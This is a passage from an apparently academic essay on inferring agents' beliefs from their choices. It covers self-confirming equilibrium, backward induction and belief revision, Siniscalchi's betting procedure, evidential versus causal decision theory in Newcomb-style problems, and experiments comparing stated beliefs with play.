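Let $p$ be the entrant's credence that entering would start a price war. Its expected payoff from entering is $2(1-p)-4p = 2-6p$, so it stays out if $p$ is above 1/3. If its credence is 0.7, it expects to lose 2.2 by entering, and it stays out every year. If the incumbent would in fact share the market, the entrant is giving up 2 a year because of a false belief, and because it never enters, it never observes anything that contradicts that belief.

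### How false beliefs survive

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-confirming equilibrium*, weaken Nash equilibrium to allow for cases like this. In a self-confirming equilibrium,

1. each player's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and
2. those beliefs are correct about every decision that play reaches.

Nash equilibrium requires the beliefs to be correct about all the other decisions too. The two firms are in a Nash equilibrium if the incumbent plans a price war, but only in a self-confirming one if it plans to share. The market looks the same in both cases, and the incumbent has no reason to prefer either plan while it is sure that nobody will enter.

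With more players, a self-confirming equilibrium can produce behaviour that no Nash equilibrium could, because different players can be wrong in different ways. Suppose two firms have a pact not to poach each other's customers. If one breaks it, a regulator will see that one did, but not which, and will punish one of the two. Each firm gets 1 while the pact holds. A firm that breaks the pact gets 0 if the regulator punishes it and 3 if the regulator punishes the other firm. A firm therefore keeps the pact only if it thinks the regulator would punish it with probability at least 2/3. The true probabilities for the two firms add up to 1, so if both had correct beliefs, at least one would break the pact. But if each is sure that the regulator would punish it, the pact lasts, and neither learns that at least one of them is wrong.

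False beliefs that discourage an action tend to last longer than false beliefs that encourage it. An entrant that wrongly expected the incumbent to share would enter and learn that it was wrong. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) make this point about government policy in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. A government gets evidence of its mistake when it adopts a bad policy, but not when it leaves a good one untried.

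A patient entrant that knows the incumbent always replies in the same way might enter once as an experiment. It loses 2.2 on average in the trial, but has a 30% chance of discovering that it can earn 2 in every later year. For an entrant that values all years equally, the trial is worthwhile if at least four more years follow, since $4 \times 0.3 \times 2 = 2.4$, which is more than 2.2. Fudenberg and Levine report that patient players will experiment enough to correct false beliefs about the first reply to an untried move, but false beliefs about what would happen after that can persist.

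Variation that looks like an experiment may not help. In one of their examples, two countries compete for foreign investment, and an international agency sets policy for both. Each unit of investment earns the country 1 and the investor 2 if the country grants a monopoly, or 3 and 1 if it insists on competition. Both countries usually grant monopolies, but occasionally one refuses and the investor puts everything into the other. Refusing monopolies therefore appears in the agency's records to drive investment away. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest, and each unit would be worth 4 in total instead of 3. But the two never refuse together. Even if each refused independently one time in ten, both would do so only one time in a hundred.

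An agency that knew the investor's payoffs could have worked this out without any data. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) study a stricter equilibrium in which players use what they know about each other's payoffs to predict replies they haven't seen. An entrant that knew the incumbent's payoffs, and thought the incumbent rational, could not expect a price war, because the incumbent gets 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting. An observer who sees the entrant stay out can therefore infer that it doubts either that the incumbent has these payoffs or that the incumbent is rational.

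### What would the incumbent think?

We now give the entrant one more move. If the incumbent shares the market, the entrant can either accept half, which gives each firm 2 as before, or undercut the incumbent, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent −3.

Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last decision. The entrant would settle, because a payoff of 2 is better than −1. The incumbent would therefore share, and so the entrant should enter. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that players will follow this path if their rationality is common knowledge and each player sees all earlier moves. "Rationality" here covers every decision, including those that a player knows it will never face. Aumann assumed there were no tied payoffs, because the result could fail with ties. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive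 games with perfect information* (2022) shows that it is enough to exclude the ties that matter to the player who is choosing.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker disagreed. In *Belief revision in games* (1998), he argues that whether a choice is rational depends on a player's policy for revising its beliefs after a surprise, as well as on its initial beliefs. Suppose the incumbent is sure that the entrant will stay out, and that the entrant would settle if it got that far. If the entrant then enters, the incumbent has to give up something it believed, and it may decide that it is dealing with a reckless firm. Let $r$ be the incumbent's new credence that the entrant would undercut it. Sharing is worth $2(1-r)-3r = 2-5r$ to the incumbent and a price war is worth 0, so it starts a war if $r$ is above 0.4. An entrant that foresees this stays out. Each player's choices are then best given the beliefs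 it has, or would have, when making them.

In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern shows that Aumann and Stalnaker are both right, because they mean different things by "if the incumbent had to move". Aumann's theorem requires that when a player imagines reaching a decision, it still rules out every plan for the rest of the game that it had ruled out before. The incumbent had ruled out undercutting, so entry can't lead it to expect undercutting. Stalnaker doesn't restrict beliefs in this way.

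In *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, Samet (1993) treats a player's plan for a decision it never faces as a hypothesis about what it would do there. In this account, only actual moves can be irrational, so an incumbent that never has to move has done nothing irrational. Rationality can therefore be common knowledge while the entrant stays out for fear of a price war, even in the original game, where a war would be foolish whatever the incumbent believed.

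The table shows whether the entrant can stay out when rationality, in each author's sense, is common knowledge.

| | Where choices must be rational | What a surprise can change | Original game | Game with undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | At every decision | Nothing that would make a ruled-out plan seem possible | No | No |
| Stalnaker | At every decision | Beliefs about what others will do next | No | Yes |
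| Samet | Only at decisions that play reaches | Any hypothesis about the rest of the game | Yes | Yes |

Samet has to assume more about the players' hypotheses to recover backward induction. The entrant must hypothesise that if it entered, the incumbent would choose rationally and would hypothesise that the entrant would choose rationally after sharing. It isn't enough for everyone to know that the incumbent expects to be rational, because the entrant could know this and still think the incumbent would be wrong about itself.

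Critics of backward induction often say that it undermines itself. It tells a player what to do by considering what would happen after a move that no rational player would make, but if someone made that move, rationality would no longer be common knowledge. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, rejects this argument and also shows how to avoid it in one famous game. Ann and Bob take turns either to stop or to continue, with these payoffs in a four-move version:

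| Who stops | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at the first move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob, at the second | 1 | 4 |
| Ann, at the third | 4 | 3 |
| Bob, at the fourth | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody | 6 | 5 |

Here we only need to assume common knowledge that players choose rationally at moves they actually reach. If the third move were the last that play could reach under this assumption, Bob would know at the second move that Ann was about to stop and leave him with 3. He could get 4 by stopping first, so he would, and play couldn't reach the third move. The same reasoning rules out every move but the first, and it doesn't depend on what anyone would do after an irrational move. Aumann acknowledges that this weaker assumption doesn't lead to backward induction in every game.

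Part of the disagreement is about knowledge. Stalnaker objects in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) that models like Aumann's treat belief as knowledge, so players never have a false belief to revise. A long-standing critic of Aumann concedes in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if we reinterpret "knowledge".

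One could also deny that these questions make sense. Suppose utilities only summarize players' choices. If the entrant would undercut the incumbent, then by definition it prefers undercutting, and we were wrong to give that outcome a payoff of −1. It is then contradictory to ask what would follow if an entrant with these payoffs undercut. Backward induction remains valid on this view, but it doesn't use such conditionals. They make sense again if we treat the game as a simplified version of a real situation in which players sometimes slip, but then backward induction depends on what we assume about the slips.

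An observer who did see a price war would have to choose between theories of how surprise changes a player's beliefs. On Stalnaker's view, the war shows that the incumbent's credence in undercutting rose to at least 0.4. Other theories limit how beliefs can change. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) study players who believe that their opponents are rational for as long as the opponents' moves are consistent with that belief. Entering is rational for a firm that expects the incumbent to share, so such an incumbent would still expect the entrant to settle. In Perea's (2004) *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, players don't doubt an opponent's rationality, but revise their beliefs about what it wants as little as possible. The incumbent might conclude that the entrant minds price wars less than it had thought, but this would give it no reason to expect reckless undercutting.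 If either theory describes the incumbent, we need another explanation for the war.

### Placing bets before play

We can't use a bet to find out what the incumbent would believe after entry. If we wait for entry before offering the bet, we will never offer it, because the entrant stays out. If we offer it beforehand, the incumbent gives probability zero both to entry and to entry followed by undercutting, so we can't divide one by the other to get the probability of undercutting given entry. The entrant's belief about a price war is hard to elicit for a different reason. Any bet on how the incumbent responds to entry is void if the entrant stays out, which it intends to do.

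Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, offers a solution to both problems. It describes a player's beliefs by a separate set of probabilities for each decision the player might face. The chain rule connects them. As *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) sets out, if $E$ is part of $D$ and $D$ is part of $C$, then

$$\mu(E \mid C) = \mu(E \mid D)\,\mu(D \mid C).$$

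Let $C$ be everything that could happen, $D$ entry, and $E$ entry followed by undercutting. If the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out, both sides are zero whatever $\mu(E \mid D)$ is. Its initial beliefs therefore don't restrict what it would believe after entry.

Siniscalchi then considers sequences of probabilities $p^1, p^2, \dots$ that

1. always give some chance to the other players' moves that would let the player reach each of its decisions, and
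2. get closer and closer to the player's actual beliefs at each of those decisions.

A strategy $s$ is structurally rational if there is at least one such sequence for which

$$U(s, p^k) \ge U(t, p^k) \quad \text{for every alternative } t \text{ and every } k.$$

A structurally rational player plans as if any surprise might happen, however unlikely. Suppose the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out, but on seeing it enter would have a credence of 0.8 that it will undercut. If entry has a small probability $\varepsilon$, planning to share is worth $2\varepsilon$ less than planning a price war, because $2 - 5 \times 0.8 = -2$. So only planning a war is structurally rational. If $\varepsilon$ were exactly zero, the incumbent would be indifferent between the plans.

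This lets Siniscalchi measure beliefs with the following procedure:

1. All players report what they plan to do at every decision, and place their bets.
2. The experimenter picks one player at random to play the game for real, and carries out the other players' reported plans.
3. A lottery with equal chances decides whether that player gets the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus for having played as it said it would. The other players get a fixed amount.

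We offer the incumbent a choice between two bets. The first pays 1 if the entrant's reported plan is to enter and undercut. The second pays $x$ if the plan is to enter, whether or not it also includes undercutting.

| Entrant's reported plan | Probability, when entry has a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ | The bet pays | The sure payment pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | $1-\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 |
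| Enter, then settle | $0.2\varepsilon$ | 0 | $x$ |
| Enter, then undercut | $0.8\varepsilon$ | 1 | $x$ |

The bet is worth $0.8\varepsilon$ and the sure payment $x\varepsilon$, so the incumbent chooses the bet if $x$ is below 0.8 and the payment if it is above. We can find the incumbent's credence by varying $x$, even though the entrant never enters.

The usual standard, sequential rationality, requires a player's choices to be best given its beliefs at each decision it reaches. This isn't enough to measure the belief, because the incumbent has to bet at the start, when it is certain that the entrant will stay out. Both options are then worth nothing, so it can choose either without violating the standard.

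The entrant's bet on a price war is easier to settle, because the incumbent's reported plan determines the outcome even if the entrant stays out. If the entrant's credence in a war is 0.7, it prefers the bet to any sure payment below 0.7. But the entrant has to trust the incumbent's report. The bonus gives the incumbent a reason to be truthful, but again only if it takes the possibility of entry seriously.

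Siniscalchi proves that if the players are structurally rational and expect the same plans from each other as in the original game, this procedure measures their beliefs correctly and leaves their strategies unchanged. Structural rationality may be hard to ensure in an experiment. The incumbent strictly prefers one option, but the difference is worth almost nothing to it, so a real manager who was sure that nobody would enter might not think very hard about the answer.

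Siniscalchi warns that making the entrant enter now and then, though it might seem simpler, can change how players reason, and therefore what they believe. In our game, the incumbent expects undercutting because the entrant chose to enter when it should have stayed out. If the incumbent knows that a lottery forced the entrant in, entry is no longer a sign of recklessness. The incumbent would go on expecting the entrant to settle, and we would measure a credence in undercutting near 0 instead of 0.8.

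### Observations of probability zero in causal games

The two-part test for belief has the same difficulty. If an agent is certain about a proposition, the agent's own model assigns probability zero to one of the two observations in the test.

In the equilibrium of the attack game where every signaller defends, the target sees a defence and holds off. Does it believe that the signaller defended? According to the test, it does only if it would have attacked after a retreat. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that strong and weak signallers retreat. The target's credence that a retreating signaller is strong is

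$$\frac{0.9a}{0.9a+0.1b},$$

so it would attack if $b$ is more than nine times $a$. When both are zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero. If the target thinks that a retreat would be a random slip, equally likely for both types, its credence after a retreat would be 0.9 and it would hold off. It would then fail the test for believing that the signaller defended, even though it saw the defence.

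The causal graph doesn't help here. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* notes that the independence relations we can read from a graph hold only when we condition on an event with positive probability. To see how the target responds to a retreat, we have to intervene on the signaller's move, and what we measure depends on how we intervene.

If we force a retreat without telling the target, and its policy stays the same, we see a reply that was already part of its policy. This doesn't show that the reply expresses a belief. When retreats have probability zero, any reply to them is compatible with a best response, and a neural network's reply to an input that was absent from its training may be a side effect of what it learned about other inputs. If the target is structurally rational, however, it will have chosen the reply that suits its credence after a retreat, so we can infer from an attack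 that this credence is at most one half.

If we tell the target that we forced the retreat, we measure a different belief. A forced retreat is no evidence about the signaller's strength, so the target's credence stays at 0.9 and it does not attack. It might have attacked a signaller that chose to retreat.

If we keep forcing retreats and let the target learn from the results, we create a new belief, and the target's reply will depend on which signallers we chose to force. If we force strong and weak signallers at the same rate, the target will learn that nine in ten retreating signallers are strong, and it will hold off. If we force only weak ones, it will learn to attack.

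We can sometimes predict an agent's decision even after it observes something to which it gave probability zero. Suppose the target's subjective model contains no weak signallers, and we add an information link that shows it a weak one. If the target accepts what it sees, it will attack, because its payoff depends only on the signaller's strength and its own move. It might instead conclude that its sensor was broken. The incumbent's decision after entry is harder to predict, because its best reply depends on what the entrant will do next. An evaluator who calculated that reply from the true probabilities would be attributing beliefs to the incumbent that it may not have.

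An intervention may therefore reveal a belief or create one, depending partly on whether the agent already had a policy for revising its beliefs in such a case. Stalnaker points out that what an agent believes on the supposition that something is true is almost the same as what it would believe after learning it. The main difference is that after learning it, the agent would also believe that it now believes it. A secret intervention can reveal the target's view of what a retreat would mean if the target already had one. If the target had never considered the possibility, it may form a belief on the spot, and we can't tell from its reply alone which happened.

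We could try to avoid interventions by asking a trained system to place bets before play, as Siniscalchi does. But if retreats never happened in training, the system's reward never depended on how it bet on them, so training would not have taught it to be structurally rational. Developers could address this by including a few retreats in training. They would then have to decide how often strong and weak signallers retreat, and the system would learn from that choice what a retreat indicates about a signaller's strength.

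## When the choice itself bears on the proposition

Most of the methods so far assume that an agent maximises expected utility. But if an agent's choice is evidence about something it is uncertain of, there are two ways to calculate expected utility, and agents with the same beliefs and desires can choose differently depending on which one they use.

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb formulated and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that is usually right has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

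| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose an agent takes only the opaque box, and we know that it values money in proportion to its amount. An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as a sign of what the predictor did. Let $r$ be the probability it gives to the predictor being right, whichever choice it makes. Taking one box is then better if

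$$1{,}000{,}000\,r > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r) + 1{,}000, \quad \text{that is, if } r > \frac{1{,}001{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000} = 0.5005.$$

We can infer that the agent thinks the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. To get a more exact figure, we could raise the sum in the transparent box until the agent took both boxes. If it switched at $980,000, we could infer a credence of 99%.

A causal reasoner considers only what its choice would bring about. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes gets $1,000 more either way, so it takes both, however good it thinks the predictor is. An observer who mistook it for an evidential reasoner would conclude that it thought the predictor no better than chance, when it might think the predictor infallible. If a causal reasoner takes only one box, it must think that its choice can affect what is in the box.

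### Two kinds of expected utility

The evidential calculation comes from Jeffrey's theory, which ranks propositions instead of bets. Armendt writes the value of an act $A$ with possible consequences $C_i$ as

$$V(A) = \sum_i P(C_i \mid A)\, V(A \text{ and } C_i).$$

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, ask instead what would happen if the agent performed the act. They replace the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional statement, "if the agent did $A$, then $C_i$ would happen", written $A > C_i$:

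$$U(A) = \sum_i P(A > C_i)\, u(A \text{ and } C_i).$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker had suggested this in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. Lewis's own version uses "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does now. If $K_i$ are these hypotheses,

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\, u(K_i \text{ and } A).$$

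Lewis's formula shows exactly what a causal reasoner must believe to take one box. Three hypotheses matter here.

| How the contents depend on the choice | Taking one box gets | Taking both gets |
|---|---|---|
| The box is full whatever the agent does | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The box is empty whatever the agent does | $0 | $1,000 |
| The box is full only if the agent takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

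Taking both gains $1,000 under the first two hypotheses and loses $999,000 under the third. A causal reasoner therefore takes one box if its credence in the third is above 0.001, for instance because it suspects that the predictor is a fraud with a trapdoor under the table. So an agent that takes one box may be an evidential reasoner who thinks the predictor is slightly better than a coin toss, or a causal reasoner who thinks there is a small chance of a trick.

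Newcomb's problem is artificial, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes medical cases with the same structure. Suppose a disease makes people crave a certain harmless food. Someone who avoids the food may think it causes the disease, or may only dislike that eating it would be evidence that they have the disease.

Some defenders of evidential reasoning think it leads to the same choices as causal reasoning. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes their "tickle" defence, which holds that sophisticated agents can break the correlation by examining their own beliefs and desires. Someone who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the disease by giving in. If this is right, even an evidential reasoner who trusts the predictor might take both boxes.

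In an ordinary causal game, the two calculations give the same result. Once the policies are fixed, the only arrows into a decision come from what the agent observes. Given that observation, the agent's choice can be evidence only about its effects. We therefore didn't need to know which kind of reasoner the target in the attack game was.

### A dilemma against a copy

The calculations give different results in games where the players' policies are related. Lewis argued in *Prisoners Dilemma* (1979) that the prisoner's dilemma can be a Newcomb problem, with the other player's move in place of the prediction.

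Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. It gets 3 if it defects and the copy cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates and the copy defects. Let $r$ be its credence that the two will make the same move. An evidential reasoner cooperates if

$$2r > 3(1-r) + r, \quad \text{that is, if } r > 0.75.$$

A causal reasoner cooperates only if it thinks its own cooperation would make the copy's cooperation more likely by over 50 percentage points, for example because it expects the copy to see its move before replying. Otherwise it defects, even if it is certain that the copy will do the same. We can therefore infer from defection that an evidential reasoner doubts the copy will match its move, but not whether a causal reasoner does.

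We can't easily measure the agent's credence by secretly changing its payoffs, as we did with the target. A copy with different payoffs is in a different situation, so the agent would have less reason to expect it to make the same move.

### Graphs that include the agents' policies

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the difference by making the agent's policy a variable. In the paper's graph of Newcomb's problem, the policy affects the decision directly and affects the prediction through the predictor's method. The decision and the prediction both affect the payoff.

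An evidential reasoner conditions on its decision, which tells it something about its policy and so about the prediction. A causal reasoner calculates as if someone had set its decision from outside. This cuts the arrow from policy to decision, so the decision carries no information about the prediction. If $D$ is the decision and $o$ is what the agent observes, they maximise, respectively,

$$E[U \mid D=d,\, o] \quad \text{and} \quad E[U \mid do(D=d),\, o].$$

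Ortega (2014) argues in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* that any agent that acts on the world must distinguish its actions from its observations in this way, because they require different changes in belief.

An agent could also choose a whole policy without first taking account of what it has seen, which MacDermott and colleagues call being "updateless". An updateless causal reasoner takes one box in Newcomb's problem without any odd beliefs about trapdoors, because its policy affects the prediction. Functional decision theory goes further and treats the policy as an abstract procedure that every copy of the agent runs. On that understanding of causation, the agent's choice affects what its copies do.

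The table shows what each kind of reasoner does in three problems. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. For this version, the table shows what each reasoner does when it sees the million.

| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Dilemma against a copy |
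|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both | Both | Defect |
| Functional, taking account of observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional (updateless) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless agent would leave $1,000 on the table beside a visible million, even while believing that both are there. So this choice alone doesn't show that an agent doubts what it sees or doesn't care about money.

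Whether an agent passes the two-part test for belief also depends on its decision rule. An evidential reasoner who takes one box may be 99% sure that the box is full. If it saw inside, it would take both boxes, whether the box was full or empty. Its actual choice differs from what it would do in either case, so it fails the test for believing that the box is full. In the transparent version, an updateless agent takes one box if it sees the million and both if it sees an empty box. If it would also take one box without looking, it passes the test with the same credence.

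To tell evidential and causal reasoners apart, we need to remove the belief that the choice affects the contents as a reason for taking a single box, while leaving the choice as evidence of the contents. We could run a trial in which a lottery dictates other agents' choices and the predictor can't foresee the result. Suppose the contents turn out to be unrelated to the dictated choices, while the predictor is still right about 99% of free ones. A causal reasoner that accepts this evidence will take both boxes. An evidential reasoner will still take one, because its own choice is free. Telling the agent that a coin decided the contents wouldn't separate the two, because it would remove both reasons and either reasoner would take both boxes.

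Updateless agents would also keep taking one box. We could identify some of them by opening the boxes, and then use the copy dilemma to find those that reason causally. But as the table shows, these three problems can't separate updateless evidential reasoners from functional ones.

The modeller still needs to know the agents' decision rule after adding policies to the graph. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* notes that including policies requires assumptions about the principles by which the agents decide. A modeller who assumes the wrong principle will infer the wrong beliefs.

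### Bets that change the odds

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example where the usual betting method fails whatever the agent's decision theory. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying.

Agents can also change the odds on purpose, like the archer who could miss if we paid him to. Suppose the signaller in the attack game is weak. It defends, certain that the target will hold off, and gets 2. We secretly offer it a ticket that pays 5 if the target attacks. If it buys the ticket it can retreat, which provokes an attack and earns it 1 from the game. It will therefore pay any price $x$ for which

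$$1 + 5 - x > 2, \quad \text{that is, any price below } 4.$$

An observer who divided the price of 4 by the prize of 5 would infer that the signaller gives an attack a probability of 0.8. Before we offered the ticket, the signaller's credence was 0. Once it has the ticket and plans to retreat, its credence is 1. The inferred 0.8 matches neither, because the price also reflects the 1 unit of utility that the signaller gives up by retreating. We could detect the error by varying the prize, since the inferred credence would change to 0.5 with a prize of 2 and 0.9 with a prize of 10.

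### Bets against a predictor

Accepting a bet may also be evidence about the proposition without affecting it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer can take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

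An evidential reasoner refuses to buy a box because whichever one it took would have a 25% chance of containing $3, which makes each box worth 75 cents to it. A causal reasoner buys one because the seller can't have predicted that it would take both boxes, so at least one of them contains money. The reasoner's credence that box 1 contains money and its credence that box 2 does must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has an expected value of $1.50 or more.

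Suppose we see an agent buy box 1 and assume it did so because it expected a profit. We will then infer that its credence in finding money there was above one third. For a causal reasoner, this inference is correct at the moment of choice. But once it has paid, it takes its own choice into account, and its credence falls to one quarter. The purchase doesn't show that it disagreed with the evidential reasoner about the seller's accuracy.

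Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, the buyer can pay 20 cents to avoid Tuesday's offer. A causal reasoner pays, because it expects that it would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. It could have kept its money by declining to pay on Monday and buying nothing on Tuesday. On Monday it treats its later choice like any other event, so it sees only a 25% chance of finding money in the box it would buy. On Tuesday it would have expected to gain at least 50 cents from buying a box, although it had learned nothing new about the seller. An evidential reasoner would also pay on Monday if it expected to reason causally on Tuesday. We can therefore infer from the payment what the agent expects to do on Tuesday, but not how it reasons on Monday.

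Even if the seller is right only 55% of the time about which of the two boxes the buyer will take, she can make a profit by putting in any amount between $2.00 and $2.22. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people often follow predictable patterns in rock-paper-scissors. One online program had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

A causal reasoner could avoid the loss by choosing at random, if the seller couldn't predict the result. But the seller might leave both boxes empty if she expects the buyer to randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who has a range of credences and judges each option by its worst case. Such a buyer refuses both of the seller's boxes, because each might well be empty, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So refusing the seller's offer doesn't by itself show that someone reasons evidentially.

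### Credences about one's own choice

How much a causal reasoner thinks the seller's boxes are worth depends on what it expects itself to do.

| What the buyer expects to do | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take box 1 | $0.75 | At least $2.25 |
| Take one or the other, with equal probability | At least $1.50 | At least $1.50 |
| Refuse both | At least $2.25 | At least $2.25 |

Several philosophers deny that an agent can have such expectations while it is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that "probabilities for acts play no role in decision making", because an agent chooses whatever it likes best. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

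Liu (2013), in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities*, describes a betting argument in which Jones is choosing between an Italian and a French restaurant, and we offer him a bet that pays if he goes to the Italian one. If his credence that he will go there were 0.6, he should pay up to 60% of the prize. But it would be foolish to pay anything and then eat French food. If he accepts the bet, he will go to the Italian restaurant and is sure to win, so he should be willing to pay nearly the whole prize. The only possible betting rates are therefore 0 and 1.

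Hájek replies that this only shows that betting rates are a bad measure of credence here, because the bet interferes with the choice. He thinks Jones has more evidence about his own choice than anyone else does, such as a slight inclination towards pasta. And Jones surely thinks himself more likely to order wine than petrol. Hájek also argues that causal decision theory needs these credences when an agent's choice is correlated with the facts its payoff depends on, as with the seller's boxes.

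Levi also argues from the assumption that a rational agent with credences about its options must be certain that it will choose rationally. The agent would then give probability zero to every irrational option, leaving nothing for principles of choice to rule out. Hájek answers that rational agents can doubt their own rationality. Even an agent without such doubts can be uncertain what it will choose until it has worked out which option is rational. Levi defends the thesis against similar criticism by Wlodek Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

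Yang Liu and Huw Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that disagreements of this kind are often about words. Agents have no credences about the acts they are considering if we define credence by betting behaviour, as Ramsey did, but they can have such credences if we define it more broadly.

If Spohn and Levi are right, a deliberating agent has no credence about its present choice for an observer to infer. When we applied Halpern and Piermont's method to the signaller, we treated its own move as an ordinary variable. On Spohn and Levi's view, a probability for that move would be part of our description of the signaller, but not one of its beliefs.

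Hájek points out that the gap would spread to other propositions. If an agent is sure that its copy will do whatever it does, a credence about the copy's move would fix a credence about its own. So if it can't have a credence about its own move while deliberating, it can't have one about the copy's move either. It could still have conditional credences, such as 0.99 that the copy will cooperate if the agent does, as long as we don't define these as ratios of ordinary credences. An evidential reasoner needs only these conditional credences to choose, so we could still infer something about them from its choice.

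If Hájek is right, the credence exists but a direct bet won't reveal it. With an AI system, we could offer a bet on what a copy will choose in the same situation, without telling the copy. A causal reasoner has no reason to change its own choice because of this bet, so the price it will pay can show how likely it thinks the copy is to choose each option. An evidential reasoner might change its choice to match the bet, because its own choice is good evidence of the copy's. If the prize were large enough, the price would mostly show how closely the evidential reasoner expects the copy's choice to match its own.

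## Whether choices match stated credences

The methods so far work mainly from what an agent does. People and language models can also state how confident they are, so we can check their choices against their stated credences. Suppose the target in the attack game sees a defence, says it is 90% sure that the signaller is strong, and attacks anyway. With the original payoffs, a target with that credence should not attack. Either it didn't act on the credence it stated, or we are wrong about what it wants or how it chooses.

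Economists look for such mismatches by paying people both to play games and to predict their opponents' moves. In the three main experiments below, between a quarter and a half of choices don't fit the player's own prediction.

### Paying for honest predictions

The quadratic scoring rule, which we met in the example of the paralysed husband, is called proper because an honest report earns the highest expected payment. Someone who reports a probability $r$ gets $1-(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't. If their true credence is $p$, their expected payment is

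$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when $r = p$.

But someone who dislikes risk does better by reporting a number closer to one half, which makes the two payments more equal. Many experimenters therefore use a binarized rule, which rewards reports with a chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should then report their true credence, whatever their attitude to risk.

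The formula also shows that the incentive is weak, since a report that is wrong by 0.1 lowers the expected payment by only 1% of the maximum.

### Three experiments

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play a game 60 times in fixed pairs. In each round, both players chose green or red and split 8 points. The first player got 6 points if both chose green, 5 if both chose red and 3 otherwise. Before each choice, players wrote down how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each colour. They could earn up to 10 cents for each prediction under the quadratic rule, or $6 over the experiment, while players earned about $15 on average. Nyarko and Schotter kept the payments for predictions small so that pairs wouldn't settle into predictable play just to collect them.

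A first player who expects green with probability $g$ gets $3+3g$ on average from green and $5-2g$ from red, so they should choose green if $g$ is above 0.4. About 75% of choices were best responses to the stated beliefs, compared with 50% for random choice. This is a lenient test because green is the best response to every belief above 0.4, so a first player who was 90% sure of green but reported 50% would still pass.

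Instead of asking players what they expect, researchers can assume that players expect their opponent to make each choice as often as in past rounds. These assumed beliefs fitted only about 55% of choices and differed from the stated beliefs by about 0.25 on average, but they predicted opponents' choices slightly better. Players earned $4.26 on average for their stated beliefs and would have earned $4.43 by reporting their opponent's past frequencies.

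*Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) found much less agreement. Participants played 14 games once each, with three options per player, and also stated their beliefs under a quadratic scoring rule. They failed to best respond to their stated beliefs almost half of the time. Their choices and beliefs remained inconsistent even after allowing for random errors. The beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the choices did, as if people saw the game differently when predicting play than when choosing.

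*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) tested consistency in a simplified task. Each of 55 participants chose one of four labelled boxes in each of 24 tasks. The prize was €7 for choosing a different box from someone in an earlier experiment. Before choosing, participants saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. Afterwards they reported a probability for each box under a binarized scoring rule, with another €7 prize. When their reported probabilities made one box the best choice, participants had chosen it 68.4% of the time.

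| | Nyarko and Schotter | Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | Wolff and Folli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Opponent | The same person for 60 rounds | One-shot games | Past choices by other people |
| Choices that fit the stated belief | 75% | 52%, or 59% if people stated beliefs first | 68% |
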